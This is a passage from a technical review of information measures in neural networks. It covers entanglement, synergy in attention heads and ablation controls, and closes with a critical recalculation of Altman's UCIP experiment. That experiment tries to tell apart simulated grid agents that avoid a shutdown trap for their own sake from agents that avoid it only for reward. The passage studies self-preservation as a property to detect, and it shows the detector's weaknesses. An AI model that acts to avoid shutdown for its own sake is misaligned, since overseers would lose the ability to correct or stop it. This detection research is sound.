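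However, these methods recover couplings between visible units. The data do not determine the coupling between hidden units, as two small machines show. Each has two visible and two hidden units:

| | Machine with one idle hidden unit | Machine with two active hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.394 to one hidden unit, 0 to the other | 2.783 to both hidden units |
| Visible biases | −2.197 | −2.783 |
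| Hidden biases | −4.394 for the active unit, 0 for the idle one | −2.783 |
| Probabilities of visible states 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0.41, 0.09, 0.09, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.09, 0.09, 0.41 |
| Coupling between visible units | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Mutual information between hidden units | 0 | 0.222 nats |

The machines fit the data equally well and have the same visible coupling, but only one has coupled hidden units. So anyone who trains a Boltzmann machine and then measures its hidden layer, as Altman does in UCIP, needs to check that the result does not depend on which of many equally good solutions the training found. A simple way to check is to repeat the training from different starting weights.

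### Predicting which data suit a network

Physicists' entropy can also describe a dataset before any training. *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that combine nearby features first, such as the convolutional networks common in image recognition. It represents a dataset as a tensor, an array with one axis for each feature, and measures the tensor's entanglement across a division of the features into groups A and B.

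The measure is calculated by rearranging the tensor into a matrix with the axes of A as rows and those of B as columns, squaring the matrix's singular values, scaling the squares to add up to 1, and taking their entropy. The result equals the reduced-state entropy of a pure state whose amplitudes are the tensor's entries, so it measures dependence between A and B.

Alexander and colleagues analyse a network equivalent to a binary tree, which joins neighbouring features into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. They choose partitions that follow this architecture, separating contiguous blocks whose lengths are powers of two. Each block connects to the rest of the tree through a single branch, and a branch in a network of width R can carry only R independent combinations. The matrix therefore has at most R nonzero singular values, so its entropy cannot exceed ln R.

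With a width of 1,000, the limit is 6.9 nats. For 64 features with two values each, the entropy across the middle could reach 22.2 nats, and a random tensor comes near that maximum, so the network cannot closely approximate it. Alexander and colleagues also prove the converse, that sufficiently low entropy across all these partitions guarantees a good approximation. They conclude that the network can predict accurately if and only if the data have low entanglement under these partitions.

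The order of the features matters, as it did for the four hidden units that formed two pairs. Suppose a tensor's entries are 1 if features 1 and 2 agree and features 3 and 4 agree, and 0 otherwise. Swapping features 2 and 3 raises the entropy between the first half of the features and the second half from zero to 1.386 nats, and the network then needs a width of at least 4 to represent the tensor exactly.

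Alexander and colleagues found that convolutional, recurrent and local self-attention networks were more accurate when entanglement was lower, across several datasets. They also rearranged the features to reduce dependence across the cuts, which substantially improved accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the rearranged dataset contains the same information as the original.

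The improvement shows that dependence across the cuts matters, but it is not evidence for entanglement in particular. Searching for the arrangement with the lowest entanglement took too much computation, so Alexander and colleagues used a classical measure based on correlation, which was enough to find a better arrangement. The theorem also concerns what a network can represent, not whether training will find it. It covers a network with polynomial activation functions, and the support for more common networks is experimental.

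### Features that look separate but act together

None of the results so far shows that statistically separate parts have separate effects on a network's behavior. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They also controlled how often certain values occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder to break the models' activations into features.

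The features looked well separated when judged by correlation. Most carried information about only one property, and simple classifiers could recover all four properties almost perfectly. The main flaw was that each property was spread over several features, and a classifier generally needed about ten to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a feature might have little effect on its own property but would not affect the others.

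To test this, they took the feature most strongly correlated with each value of a property and set it to five times its maximum activation. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. The intended value became more likely, but values of unrelated properties changed too.

Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity as the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other properties. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation in the training data. The four properties have 11 values, and seven to nine of them belong to properties other than the intended one. A selectivity of 0.25 therefore means that these unrelated values change, on average, about half as much as the intended one. The best feature changed its intended value more than all the unrelated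 values combined in only two of the twelve settings.

When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate changes (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. The same can happen in a simple network with independent hidden units x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and y₂ = x₂. The mutual information between the units is zero and their effects add exactly, but changing x₂ alters both outputs. Coupling measures applied to x₁ and x₂ cannot detect this side effect because it depends on how later layers use the units.

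The choice of intervention may have made the side effects larger, because five times the maximum is outside a feature's normal range. Mueller and colleagues also note, citing earlier work by Arad and colleagues, that the features that best detect a property in the input may differ from those that control it in the output. If so, the features could still be valid descriptions of the input, but correlation with a property would not identify the part of the network that controls it.

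### Kinds of structure and scale

| Source | Known structure | Statistic | What it recovered | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | Five random processes | Dimensions and overlap of subspaces | A separate subspace for each process | Up to 480 coordinates; 432 tokens |
| Schwarcz | Interacting hidden variables | PCA of output beliefs | Whether a network used the interactions | Two variables; 1,000 hidden units |
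| Cossu and colleagues | Couplings in the Ising model | Formula applied to RBM weights | Couplings between visible units | One- and two-dimensional Ising models |
| Alexander and colleagues | Features of datasets, with no planted structure | Entropy across cuts of the features | Which data suit locally connected networks | Several datasets and three types of network |
| Mueller and colleagues | Four labelled properties of sentences | Correlation, then steering | Features specific to one property, but rarely selective control | Models with 70 million and about 2 billion parameters |

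The clearest successes were with independent processes and pairwise couplings in small, artificial systems. In the much larger language models, the statistics recovered the labels but did not predict what the features would do.

None of these studies measured mutual information or reduced-state entropy between two groups of hidden units and compared it with a division the experimenters had planted. The networks trained by Shai and colleagues would be a good start. The independent processes should give values near zero and the chain should give positive values, while a cut through the middle of a process's subspace should give a high value in both cases.

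## Testing by intervention whether coupled units matter

Two groups of hidden units can share information that the rest of the network never uses. To find out whether the units matter, a researcher has to change their activations and observe the effect on the output. The usual method is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero, its average value, or noise.

Three small circuits show what ablation adds to measuring coupling. Each has two hidden units, A and B, and an output Y. The last three columns show how often Y keeps its original value after ablation.

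| Circuit | I(A;B) | A set to 0 | B set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copy the same fair coin; Y = A | 0.693 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A and B copy the same fair coin; Y = A OR B | 0.693 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A and B are independent fair coins; Y = A XOR B | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two circuits have the same coupling, but only the first fails without A. In the third, the units have no mutual information, yet the output depends on both.

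The second circuit also shows how ablation can mislead. If we remove one unit at a time, neither seems to matter, because each can replace the other. And if we set A to 1 instead of 0, Y is always 1, which matches its original value only half the time. The result of an ablation therefore depends on which units we remove together and what values we replace them with.

In partial information decomposition (PID) terms, the units carry redundant information about Y in the second circuit and synergistic information in the third. This suggests that in larger networks, removing synergistic units should do more damage than removing redundant ones.

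### Coupling during training

Coupling can fall while a network improves. In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines from different random starting points to classify handwritten digits. Each had 20 hidden units and a visible layer that held the image and its label. They sampled pairs of hidden units and decomposed the information each pair carried about the label. They used Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy with shuffle subtraction, and report that two newer definitions gave qualitatively identical results.

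The mutual information between hidden units rose early in training, peaked midway and then fell almost to zero, while the classification error kept falling. The units first learned redundant information about the digits and later specialised, each learning something unique. During this later phase, about half of them lost information about the label. Tax and colleagues could not firmly explain this loss, but suggested that these units might have come to rely more on synergy.

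The entropy of single units rose quickly and then stayed between about 0.55 and 0.62 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693, even as the mutual information between them disappeared. Using high coupling as a sign of learning would have ranked the half-trained networks above the finished ones, and measuring only the entropy of single units would have missed the change in coupling.

### Lesions in small networks

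Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, tested the prediction about synergistic units. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on two tasks. COPY requires the network to output the first of two input bits, and XOR requires it to combine both. They calculated each unit's average pairwise synergy with the other units in its layer. They then switched off units one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic in each layer.

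Removing the most synergistic units did more damage, especially in the XOR networks. Proca and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training and made the hidden layers more redundant. COPY networks trained this way could lose more than half their units before performance suffered, but XOR networks still deteriorated quickly when they lost synergistic units.

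Both sets of removed units came from the same layers, so a difference between layers cannot explain the result. However, the least synergistic units may include some that never switch on. These units have no synergy with anything and removing them does no harm, so the comparison may partly be between active and inactive units. Removing randomly chosen active units would be a better control. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between three possible reasons that Proca and colleagues give for the damage. Synergistic units may carry more information in total, the task may need them to combine its inputs, or their information may be easier to disrupt.

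Proca and colleagues also changed the tasks to see how synergy responded. In one experiment, agents in a simulated 3D environment had to move forwards or backwards to reach a reward. The types of barriers around an agent represented bits, and the XOR of the bits gave the correct direction. When agents switched from two bits to three, their synergy increased, although they did not fully master the new task. When they switched to longer platforms but still had two bits, they learned the task, but their synergy did not change significantly.

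In another experiment, recurrent networks learned pairs of decision tasks. Networks that practised both tasks in alternation had more synergy if the tasks used different input channels than if they used the same one. When networks instead learned the different-channel tasks one after the other, they partly forgot the first and had less synergy. In these experiments, synergy was associated with combining several sources of information. Proca and colleagues ran their analyses with two definitions of redundancy to check that the results were consistent.

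### A synergistic core in language models

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied a similar analysis to language models. Their units were attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are alternative subnetworks within a layer, and only some of them process each token.

They gave each model 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to imagining a new sport, and had it generate 100 tokens in response to each. At every token, they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Each prompt yielded a series of 100 lengths for each head.

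Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to every pair of heads, treating each token as one time step. They kept two of its 16 atoms, the information that is synergistic and stays synergistic at the next token, and the information that is redundant and stays redundant. They averaged each atom over time and prompts, and then, for each head, over all its pairs.

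Finally, they ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first. A high synergy-redundancy rank can therefore come from high synergy or from low redundancy. Take three heads with almost the same synergy:

| Head | Synergy | Redundancy | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.10 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
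| 3 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Head 3 scores as the most synergistic, but its synergy is only 7 per cent higher than head 1's, whereas its redundancy is 90 per cent lower. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two atoms but subtracts one value directly from the other. This takes their sizes into account, but the atom that varies more between heads dominates the score.

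In all the models, the average rank was highest in the middle layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call these layers a synergistic core, after a similar pattern Luppi and colleagues found in the human brain. They also treated the pairwise values as connections in a network. The synergy network had short paths between heads, while the redundancy network divided more clearly into clusters.

To check whether training produced the core, they repeated the analysis on copies of Pythia-1B saved at different stages of training. The pattern was absent at the start and formed gradually, which is good evidence that the transformer architecture alone does not produce it, at least in this model. But the general procedure has each model generate its own responses. If they followed it here, the text changed along with the weights, because an untrained model produces random tokens. Running every copy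 on the same text would remove this difference.

### Removing, disturbing and retraining the heads

The measurements so far describe how the lengths of the heads' outputs vary together. The synergy is information about the pair's own next values, so measuring it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this with three interventions.

First, they removed heads or experts one by one, in order of synergy-redundancy rank or in random order. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and damaged models. Both models read the text that the intact model had written, so early differences could not grow by causing the damaged model to write different text. In all four models tested, removal in order of rank changed the predictions more than removal in five random orders did.

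This divergence measures how much the damage changes the model's predictions, and a large change isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose the intact model gives "big" a probability of 0.9 and "large" 0.1, and the damaged model swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is 1.758 nats, although the sentence means the same with either word.

In the second intervention, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured harm by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of the 25 per cent most synergistic heads and testing the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell substantially more than when they added noise to random heads, and adding noise to the redundant core had the smallest effect. The paper plots the results of both damage experiments but gives no effect sizes in the text.

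It does give effect sizes for the third intervention, which trained only half of the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and left the others unchanged. The trained half was either the most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random selection, with five training runs for each. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The effect size used was Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between runs, with a small correction. For the synergistic half, it was about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half.

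These g values measure the difference between groups relative to the variation between runs, so they don't show how many percentage points accuracy improved. A g of 5.0 corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point if accuracy varies by 0.2 points between runs, and about ten points if it varies by two. The estimates are also imprecise because each group had only five runs. The approximate 95 per cent interval is about 0 to 2.8 for the comparison with random heads and 2.5 to 7.5 for the one with redundant heads.

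Training a random half of the heads gave a result closer to that of the synergistic half than to that of the redundant half. If the spread between runs was similar in all groups, the result was about 1.4 standard deviations below the synergistic half and 3.6 above the redundant half. Since a random half contains both kinds of head, most of the difference between the synergistic and redundant halves seems to come from the poor results of training redundant heads.

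The three groups did not differ significantly under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which could use any part of the network. This is plausible, but five runs per group would also miss a moderate difference.

### Were the random heads a fair comparison?

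The damage experiments compare sets of equal size, with the same number of parameters. But the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while random heads come from everywhere. Suppose that removing a head from the middle layers costs two points of accuracy and removing one from elsewhere costs one point, whatever its synergy. If half of the heads are in the middle layers, removing ten heads could give these results:

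| Heads removed | From middle layers | From elsewhere | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most synergistic | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Random | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Most redundant | 1 | 9 | 11 |

This is the same order as in the MATH experiment, although synergy plays no part in the example.

Some evidence supports this possibility. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimated the importance of each head in TinyLlama, a small model with 22 layers, on 500 school mathematics problems. It used an approximate Shapley value, which averages a head's contribution over different sets of other heads. The most important heads were mainly in layers 8 to 16. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which removing middle layers did little harm to performance. If models generally depend less on their middle layers, a middle position would make the observed result less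 likely.

They reconcile these findings by suggesting that the earlier studies used tasks that did not require much integration. Testing this would mean damaging networks in the same way on tasks that do and do not require it, as Proca and colleagues did with XOR and COPY. The simplest control for position is to damage a random head from the same layer in place of each synergistic head. If the difference in effect remains, position cannot explain it.

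Heads also differ in the size of their outputs, and removing a head with a large output changes the network's shared vector more than removing one with a small output. Adding noise can create the opposite problem, because the same amount of noise disturbs small weights more than large ones. Since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe matching only the number of parameters, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from size. A better control would also match the average length of the outputs and scale the noise to each head's weights.

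The length of a head's output is a limited signal, as the paper acknowledges. If the output changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), its effect on later layers may reverse, but its length remains 1, so ΦID computed from lengths does not detect the change.

Even a perfectly matched ablation would not isolate the effect of synergy. All three interventions damage or train heads that the researchers selected by synergy-redundancy rank, and none of them changes only the heads' synergy. The interventions can show that the rank is useful for finding important heads, but those heads may be important for another reason.

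### From pairs to larger groups

A model with 300 heads has 44,850 pairs, few enough to measure, but an average over pairs can miss interactions among larger groups. For example, suppose three hidden units are independent fair coin flips, and Y is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two of the units carry no information about Y, so their pairwise synergy is zero, but all three together determine Y. Riedl and Rosas accept this limit and describe the synergistic core as a finding about how common pairwise synergy is, not about all the interactions in a model.

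Ablation can test larger groups when there are few units. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied ten attention heads in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The experiment ablated every subset of the heads, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in total, and measured the model's preference for the correct name. Three heads had almost no effect when removed alone but contributed substantially in pairs. The strongest synergy was between heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that suppress the repeated name.

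"Synergy" here describes the effects of removing heads, so it may differ from synergy in ΦID. In the circuit with Y = A OR B, removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both does. The ablations therefore interact, even though the units' information about Y is redundant. Redundancy is one possible explanation whenever heads seem unimportant alone but important together.

Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impossible, since even thirty heads have about a billion combinations. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, so their results include the effects of larger groups, but a single sequence of removals is not enough to identify which groups are responsible.

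### Another definition of redundancy

It is unclear which definition of redundancy the synergistic-core study used. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's, which takes the smaller contribution for each outcome of the target and then averages. But Riedl and Rosas write that the study, which Rosas also worked on, used minimum mutual information, which averages first and then takes the smaller total.

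Williams and Beer's definition and minimum mutual information can give quite different values. Suppose Y is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, source A shows only whether Y is 1, and source B shows only whether Y is 3. Each source has 0.637 nats of information about Y, and together they have 1.099. Williams and Beer's definition gives 0.405 nats of redundancy and 0.231 nats of synergy. Minimum mutual information gives 0.637 nats of redundancy and exactly twice as much synergy, 0.462 nats.

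Riedl and Rosas describe a third approach, which defines synergy as the most one can learn about the target from a signal that reveals nothing about any single source. If A and B are independent fair coins and Y = A AND B, the best such signal is whether A and B differ. The synergy is then 0.216 nats, compared with 0.347 nats under minimum mutual information.

Such differences would not matter if they affected all heads alike, because the study uses only the order of the heads. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report results for only one definition, so it is unknown whether another would give the same order. Repeating the analysis with another definition would require no new recordings and would show whether the middle layers still rank highest and whether the same heads are in the top quarter.

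### The case for information decomposition

In their position paper, Riedl and Rosas object that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" loosely for attention heads that interact, agents that work together and people who work with AI. Without a shared definition, researchers cannot compare these claims or properly disagree about them. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

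They also distinguish five levels of evidence: detecting synergy, locating it, showing by intervention that it has an effect, controlling it, and using it to make successful predictions. They credit the synergistic-core study with the first four, counting the ablations as causal evidence and the reinforcement learning as control. For the fifth, they offer conjectures for future experiments. One is that O-information will change from positive to negative at the moment of "grokking", when a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. They would reject this conjecture if O-information drifted smoothly instead.

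Their other main example is an earlier experiment by Riedl. In groups of ten, language-model agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl randomly assigned each group plain instructions, instructions that gave each agent a personality, or instructions to think about what the others might do. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did. The random assignment shows that the instructions changed how the agents interacted, but not that synergy caused the success, because the instructions could have helped in another way.

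One of the four objections that Riedl and Rosas answer is that researchers could use mutual information or O-information instead. They reply that these measures are useful, but that interpreting them requires the concepts of PID. Another objection is that researchers already study interactions with other frameworks, such as networks of higher-order connections. Riedl and Rosas reply that these frameworks describe the structure of an interaction but not the type of information in it. A third objection is that attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams are too different to compare. They reply that this is an empirical question, which their predictions can help settle.

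Their demand for precise claims is reasonable, but the condition excludes very little. The AND gate above meets it because its synergy is positive. In other cases, such as a target that records two independent coin flips, whether the condition is met depends on how redundancy is defined. Riedl and Rosas point out that this problem disappears when redundancy must be close to zero, for instance because one source carries almost no information about the target on its own.

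In addition, the synergistic-core study measures synergy about the heads' next activations, whereas their condition refers to task-relevant outcomes. The study relies on ablations to connect this synergy to the task, so the controls for those ablations matter a great deal.

Following the paper's own checklist would address several of these weaknesses. Researchers would state how large a group they tested, try a second definition of redundancy that could give a different result, and vary the time step. For data recorded over time, they would also compare the results with those from block-shuffled data. The checklist also includes the cautions that synergy in recorded activity is not the same as synergy under intervention, and that behaviour involving many units need not come from a mechanism that involves many units.

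### Integrated information and theory of mind

Riedl and Rosas also conjecture that text about what other people believe should increase synergy in a model's core heads. The ability to reason about other people's beliefs and intentions is called theory of mind. In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) had already looked for a related effect, using measures from the two latest versions of Tononi's integrated information theory.

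Li fed existing responses to theory-of-mind tests, along with the test questions, into language models. Each token produced a vector of activations, and Li treated the sequence of vectors as the changing state of a network whose nodes were the vector's coordinates. Li then tested whether measures of integrated information reflected how well the responses had done on the test. For comparison, Li used ordinary summaries of the same vectors, which are unrelated to consciousness. If these summaries also differed between better and worse responses, the difference could come from how language models represent text in general.

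Li found no statistically significant indicators of consciousness across layers and stretches of text, though some analyses that rearranged the data showed patterns that Li calls intriguing.

This result weakens the hope that integrated information would pick out good performance on theory-of-mind tests. It does not establish that integration is irrelevant to theory of mind, because Li's measures describe a network constructed from recorded sequences, not the language model's own wiring. Nor is it strong evidence against machine consciousness, even for those who accept integrated information theory. The theory's proponents already argue that software cannot be conscious because it lacks the right kind of causal structure.

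### Capability and organisation, not goals

These experiments support a limited link between synergy and capability. The evidence is strongest in small networks, where experimenters know which tasks require combining inputs and can compare units in the same layer. In language models, the synergy-redundancy rank seems to identify heads that matter for mathematics, but the position and size of those heads may explain part of the effect.

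None of the experiments tests whether coupling reveals a goal. They measure changes in predicted tokens, accuracy on problems or success at a task. The reinforcement learning experiment comes closest, because it trains a model to obtain reward. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the same training procedure for all three groups of heads. To test for goals, they would have had to vary what the model was rewarded for.

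The agents in the 3D environment showed higher synergy when they had to combine three bits instead of two, although they were still looking for the same reward. A difference in synergy between two agents could therefore come from the information their tasks require, even if both have the same goal.

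## Reading an agent's goals: the UCIP experiment and a recalculation

Altman's UCIP experiment is the first described here to compare agents with different goals. He programs some simulated agents to stay in operation for its own sake and others to collect reward, then tests whether an entropy computed from records of their behaviour distinguishes the two kinds of agent. He reports that it does so perfectly, but the formulas he publishes imply that this entropy reflects no coupling between the two groups of hidden units.

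### Agents on a grid

The agents live on a walled grid of 10 × 10 cells and move north, south, east or west at each step. One cell is a goal, and another is a trap that shuts the agent down. The terminal agent avoids the trap to stay alive for its own sake, while the instrumental agent avoids it only because an agent that has been shut down earns nothing. A third agent moves at random, and three kinds of control agent test whether the method gives false alarms.

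Each record covers 100 steps and has seven numbers per step: the agent's two coordinates, its action, its reward, a safety signal, its closeness to the goal, and whether it is alive. The main experiment uses 30 records for each kind of agent.

Altman's quantum Boltzmann machine (QBM) has seven visible units, one for each number recorded at a step, and eight hidden units, with transverse field Γ = 0.5 and inverse temperature β = 1. Altman's sample code in *Persistence Signal Detector (UCIP)*, the project's software repository, trains a single machine on the pooled steps of all the agents. The weights are then the same for every agent, so the machine's entropy at any step depends only on the seven numbers recorded at that step. Two agents with identical records therefore get identical scores, even if their goals differ.

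UCIP doesn't rely on entropy alone. It classifies a record as terminal only if the record meets four positive criteria and passes two filters:

| Test | What it measures | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-state entropy | Uncertainty of hidden units 1 to 4 | above 1.9657 |
| Mutual information | Information shared by the visible and hidden units | above 0.3 |
| Eigenmode persistence | Overlap of the hidden state's main directions between successive time windows | above 0.6507 |
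| Perturbation resilience | Stability of these directions under added noise | above 0.9860 |
| Spectral periodicity (filter) | Share of the signal's power at its dominant frequencies | below 0.28 |
| Autocorrelation (filter) | Average similarity of the features to their own earlier values | below 0.24 |

The mutual information in this gate is between the visible and hidden layers, so it shows whether the hidden units respond to the observations. None of the six tests measures whether hidden units 1 to 4 share information with hidden units 5 to 8.

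Altman fixed the thresholds before the evaluation and did not adjust them afterwards. The first two thresholds come from an earlier calibration on the first 50 records of each kind. Because every experiment uses the same random seed, 42, a replication should check that those 50 records do not include the 30 used to test the gate.

### Reported results and failures

The terminal agents' mean entropy was 0.381 nats higher than the instrumental agents', and Altman reports 100 per cent accuracy. In a separate run that used only entropy, every terminal record scored above every instrumental one (AUC = 1.0). A permutation test, which shuffles the agents' labels, gave p < 0.001.

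Altman asks readers to interpret the perfect separation narrowly, and the statistics support this. Even with no false alarms in 30 instrumental records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The 30 records of each kind also come from a single agent design, so the permutation test shows that these two designs produce different records, but it can't show that terminal and instrumental agents differ in general.

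The gap remained when Altman gave the agents a memory of earlier steps. It was 0.863 with a memory of one step, 0.617 with five and 0.690 with ten. Eigenmode persistence was also higher for the terminal agents, by up to 0.195, when the time windows were at least 20 steps long. With ten-step windows the difference reversed to −0.117, which Altman considers an artefact of short windows.

Another test measured how much the hidden state changed when the agent faced a shutdown event. Before the event, this divergence averaged 0.474 for terminal agents and 0.356 for instrumental ones, but 0.558 for agents that moved at random. A high value therefore does not identify an agent that cares about continuing. Altman treats these figures as descriptive only.

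He also reports several clear failures. He tested the trained QBM in another environment, a one-dimensional corridor of length 50 with a safe zone at one end and a terminal zone at the other. The records had the same seven features, but the gap was −0.035, so the instrumental agents now had slightly higher entropy. Altman concludes that the QBM must be retrained for each new domain.

The gap also shrank on larger grids, from 0.863 on a 10 × 10 grid to 0.232 on a 20 × 20 grid and 0.0025 on a 50 × 50 grid. One possible reason is that the records have a fixed length of 100 moves. Crossing the smallest grid from corner to corner takes 18 moves, while crossing the largest takes 98. Many agents on the largest grid may never reach the goal or the trap, so agents with different goals could leave similar records.

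UCIP's most serious practical problem was false positives among the control agents. It wrongly classified 40 to 75 per cent of mimicry agents as terminal, depending on the setting, and 40 per cent of high-entropy agents, while Altman's own limit for deployment is 25 per cent. The filters rejected the cyclic agents. The five mimicry rates (0.65, 0.55, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.45) are all multiples of 0.05, which would fit 20 agents per setting. With so few agents, the differences between settings could be due to chance, but the average of 56 per cent is far above the limit.

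### What the entropy contains

The following recalculation uses only the published formulas and settings. Altman's Hamiltonian has no term that joins two hidden units, so their thermal state for one observation v factorises, for the reason given in the section on choosing a state. Hidden unit j depends on v only through its total bias,

cⱼ(v) = bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼvᵢ

which is the unit's own bias plus the weighted sum of the seven features.

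The mutual information between units 1–4 (group A) and units 5–8 (group B) is therefore exactly zero for every observation, whatever the agent's goal and whatever the trained weights. The entropy of group A is simply the sum of the entropies of its four units:

S(A) = s(c₁) + s(c₂) + s(c₃) + s(c₄)

s(c) = ln(2 cosh E) − E tanh E  with  E = β√(c² + Γ²)

The entropy of a single unit is highest when its total bias is zero, and falls as the bias grows in either direction. With Γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the highest value is 0.582 nats, so the total for four units is at most 2.329 nats. The table gives this total when all four units have the same total bias, with and without the transverse field.

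| Total bias on each unit | S(A) with Γ = 0.5 | S(A) with Γ = 0 | I(A;B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.329 | 2.773 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.095 | 2.476 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.977 | 2.329 | 0 |
| 0.693 | 1.713 | 2.002 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.270 | 1.461 | 0 |

The detection threshold of 1.9657 nats corresponds to a total bias of about 0.51 on each unit. A record passes the entropy test if its observations push the first four hidden units only weakly towards either of their two values. Altman interprets high entropy as tightly integrated structure, but on these formulas it reflects uncertainty about the values of four separate units.

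The second and fourth rows differ by 0.381 nats, the same as the published gap. The whole gap could arise if each of the four units had no bias and a weight of 1 to the agent's closeness to the goal, and one agent stayed at a closeness of 0.4 while another stayed at 0.693. These numbers are invented, and the trained weights are certainly more complicated. But reward and closeness to the goal are among the seven features, and an agent that seeks reward will probably differ on both from one that only tries to stay alive.

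Without the transverse field, the difference between the same two rows grows to 0.475 nats, so the quantum part of the model does not create the gap in this example. The field adds a constant to the square of each unit's energy, which makes the entropy less sensitive to the bias.

Since hidden units 5 to 8 have no effect on S(A), we could delete them after training without changing the entropy of any record. If the entropy measured coupling between the halves, removing one half would have to change it. The score instead depends entirely on which four units come first in the list, and their order is arbitrary.

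To exclude states that are too close to pure noise, Altman checks that the purity of group A, Tr(ρ_A²), exceeds 1/16 by some margin. But a single unit with Γ = 0.5 and β = 1 has a purity of at least 0.607, so four independent units have a purity of at least 0.607⁴, or 0.136. The check will therefore always pass at these settings unless the margin is larger than 0.073.

If the hidden units were connected to each other, as the general Hamiltonian in *Quantum Boltzmann Machine* allows, the mutual information could differ between agents. But the reduced-state entropy of a mixed state would still be a poor measure of that difference.

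### Averaging over a record

Each record contains 100 observations, and there are two ways to summarise them. If we compute the entropy at each step and then average, the result is still a sum over single units, and the limit of 2.329 nats still applies.

We could instead average the density matrices first and compute the entropy of the result. This can create real dependence between A and B. Suppose two hidden units, one from each group, both have a total bias of +1 at half the steps and −1 at the other half. At each step their mutual information is zero. After averaging the density matrices it is 0.159 nats, because seeing one unit gives some information about which kind of step occurred, and therefore about the other unit.

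But the average is a mixture of factorised states, so it is separable however varied the observations are. The coupling also comes entirely from the shared input, so an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) would show it too. A difference between two agents could therefore arise simply because one of them met more varied situations.

Averaging the states first also raises the maximum entropy of group A from 2.329 to nearly 2.773 nats, because a unit that is strongly biased one way at half of the steps and the other way at the rest then looks almost completely random. A high entropy could therefore have either of two very different causes, weak biases at every step or strong biases that keep changing sign.

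### The collapse above ten hidden units

Altman computes the full density matrix for up to ten hidden units. For larger machines he switches to a mean-field approximation, which replaces the influence of other units on each unit by its average. He reports the following entropies for different numbers of hidden units:

| Hidden units | Terminal agents | Instrumental agents | Δ | Maximum from the formula |
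|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.032 | 1.164 |
| 8 | 1.955 | 1.918 | 0.038 | 2.329 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.493 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.658 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.822 |

The values for four and eight units are below the maximum for independent units, as the recalculation requires. This is consistent with the published Hamiltonian, but connected hidden units could also produce such values.

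The zeros are much harder to explain. If the hidden units aren't connected to each other, there is no influence between them to approximate, so a correct mean-field calculation should give the exact answer. That answer is a sum of unit entropies, which takes almost no time to compute even for twenty thousand units. With 12 hidden units, group A has six, and its entropy would be 2.965 nats if each unit had a total bias of 0.5. For the sum to round to zero at four decimal places, all six would need total biases above about 7.

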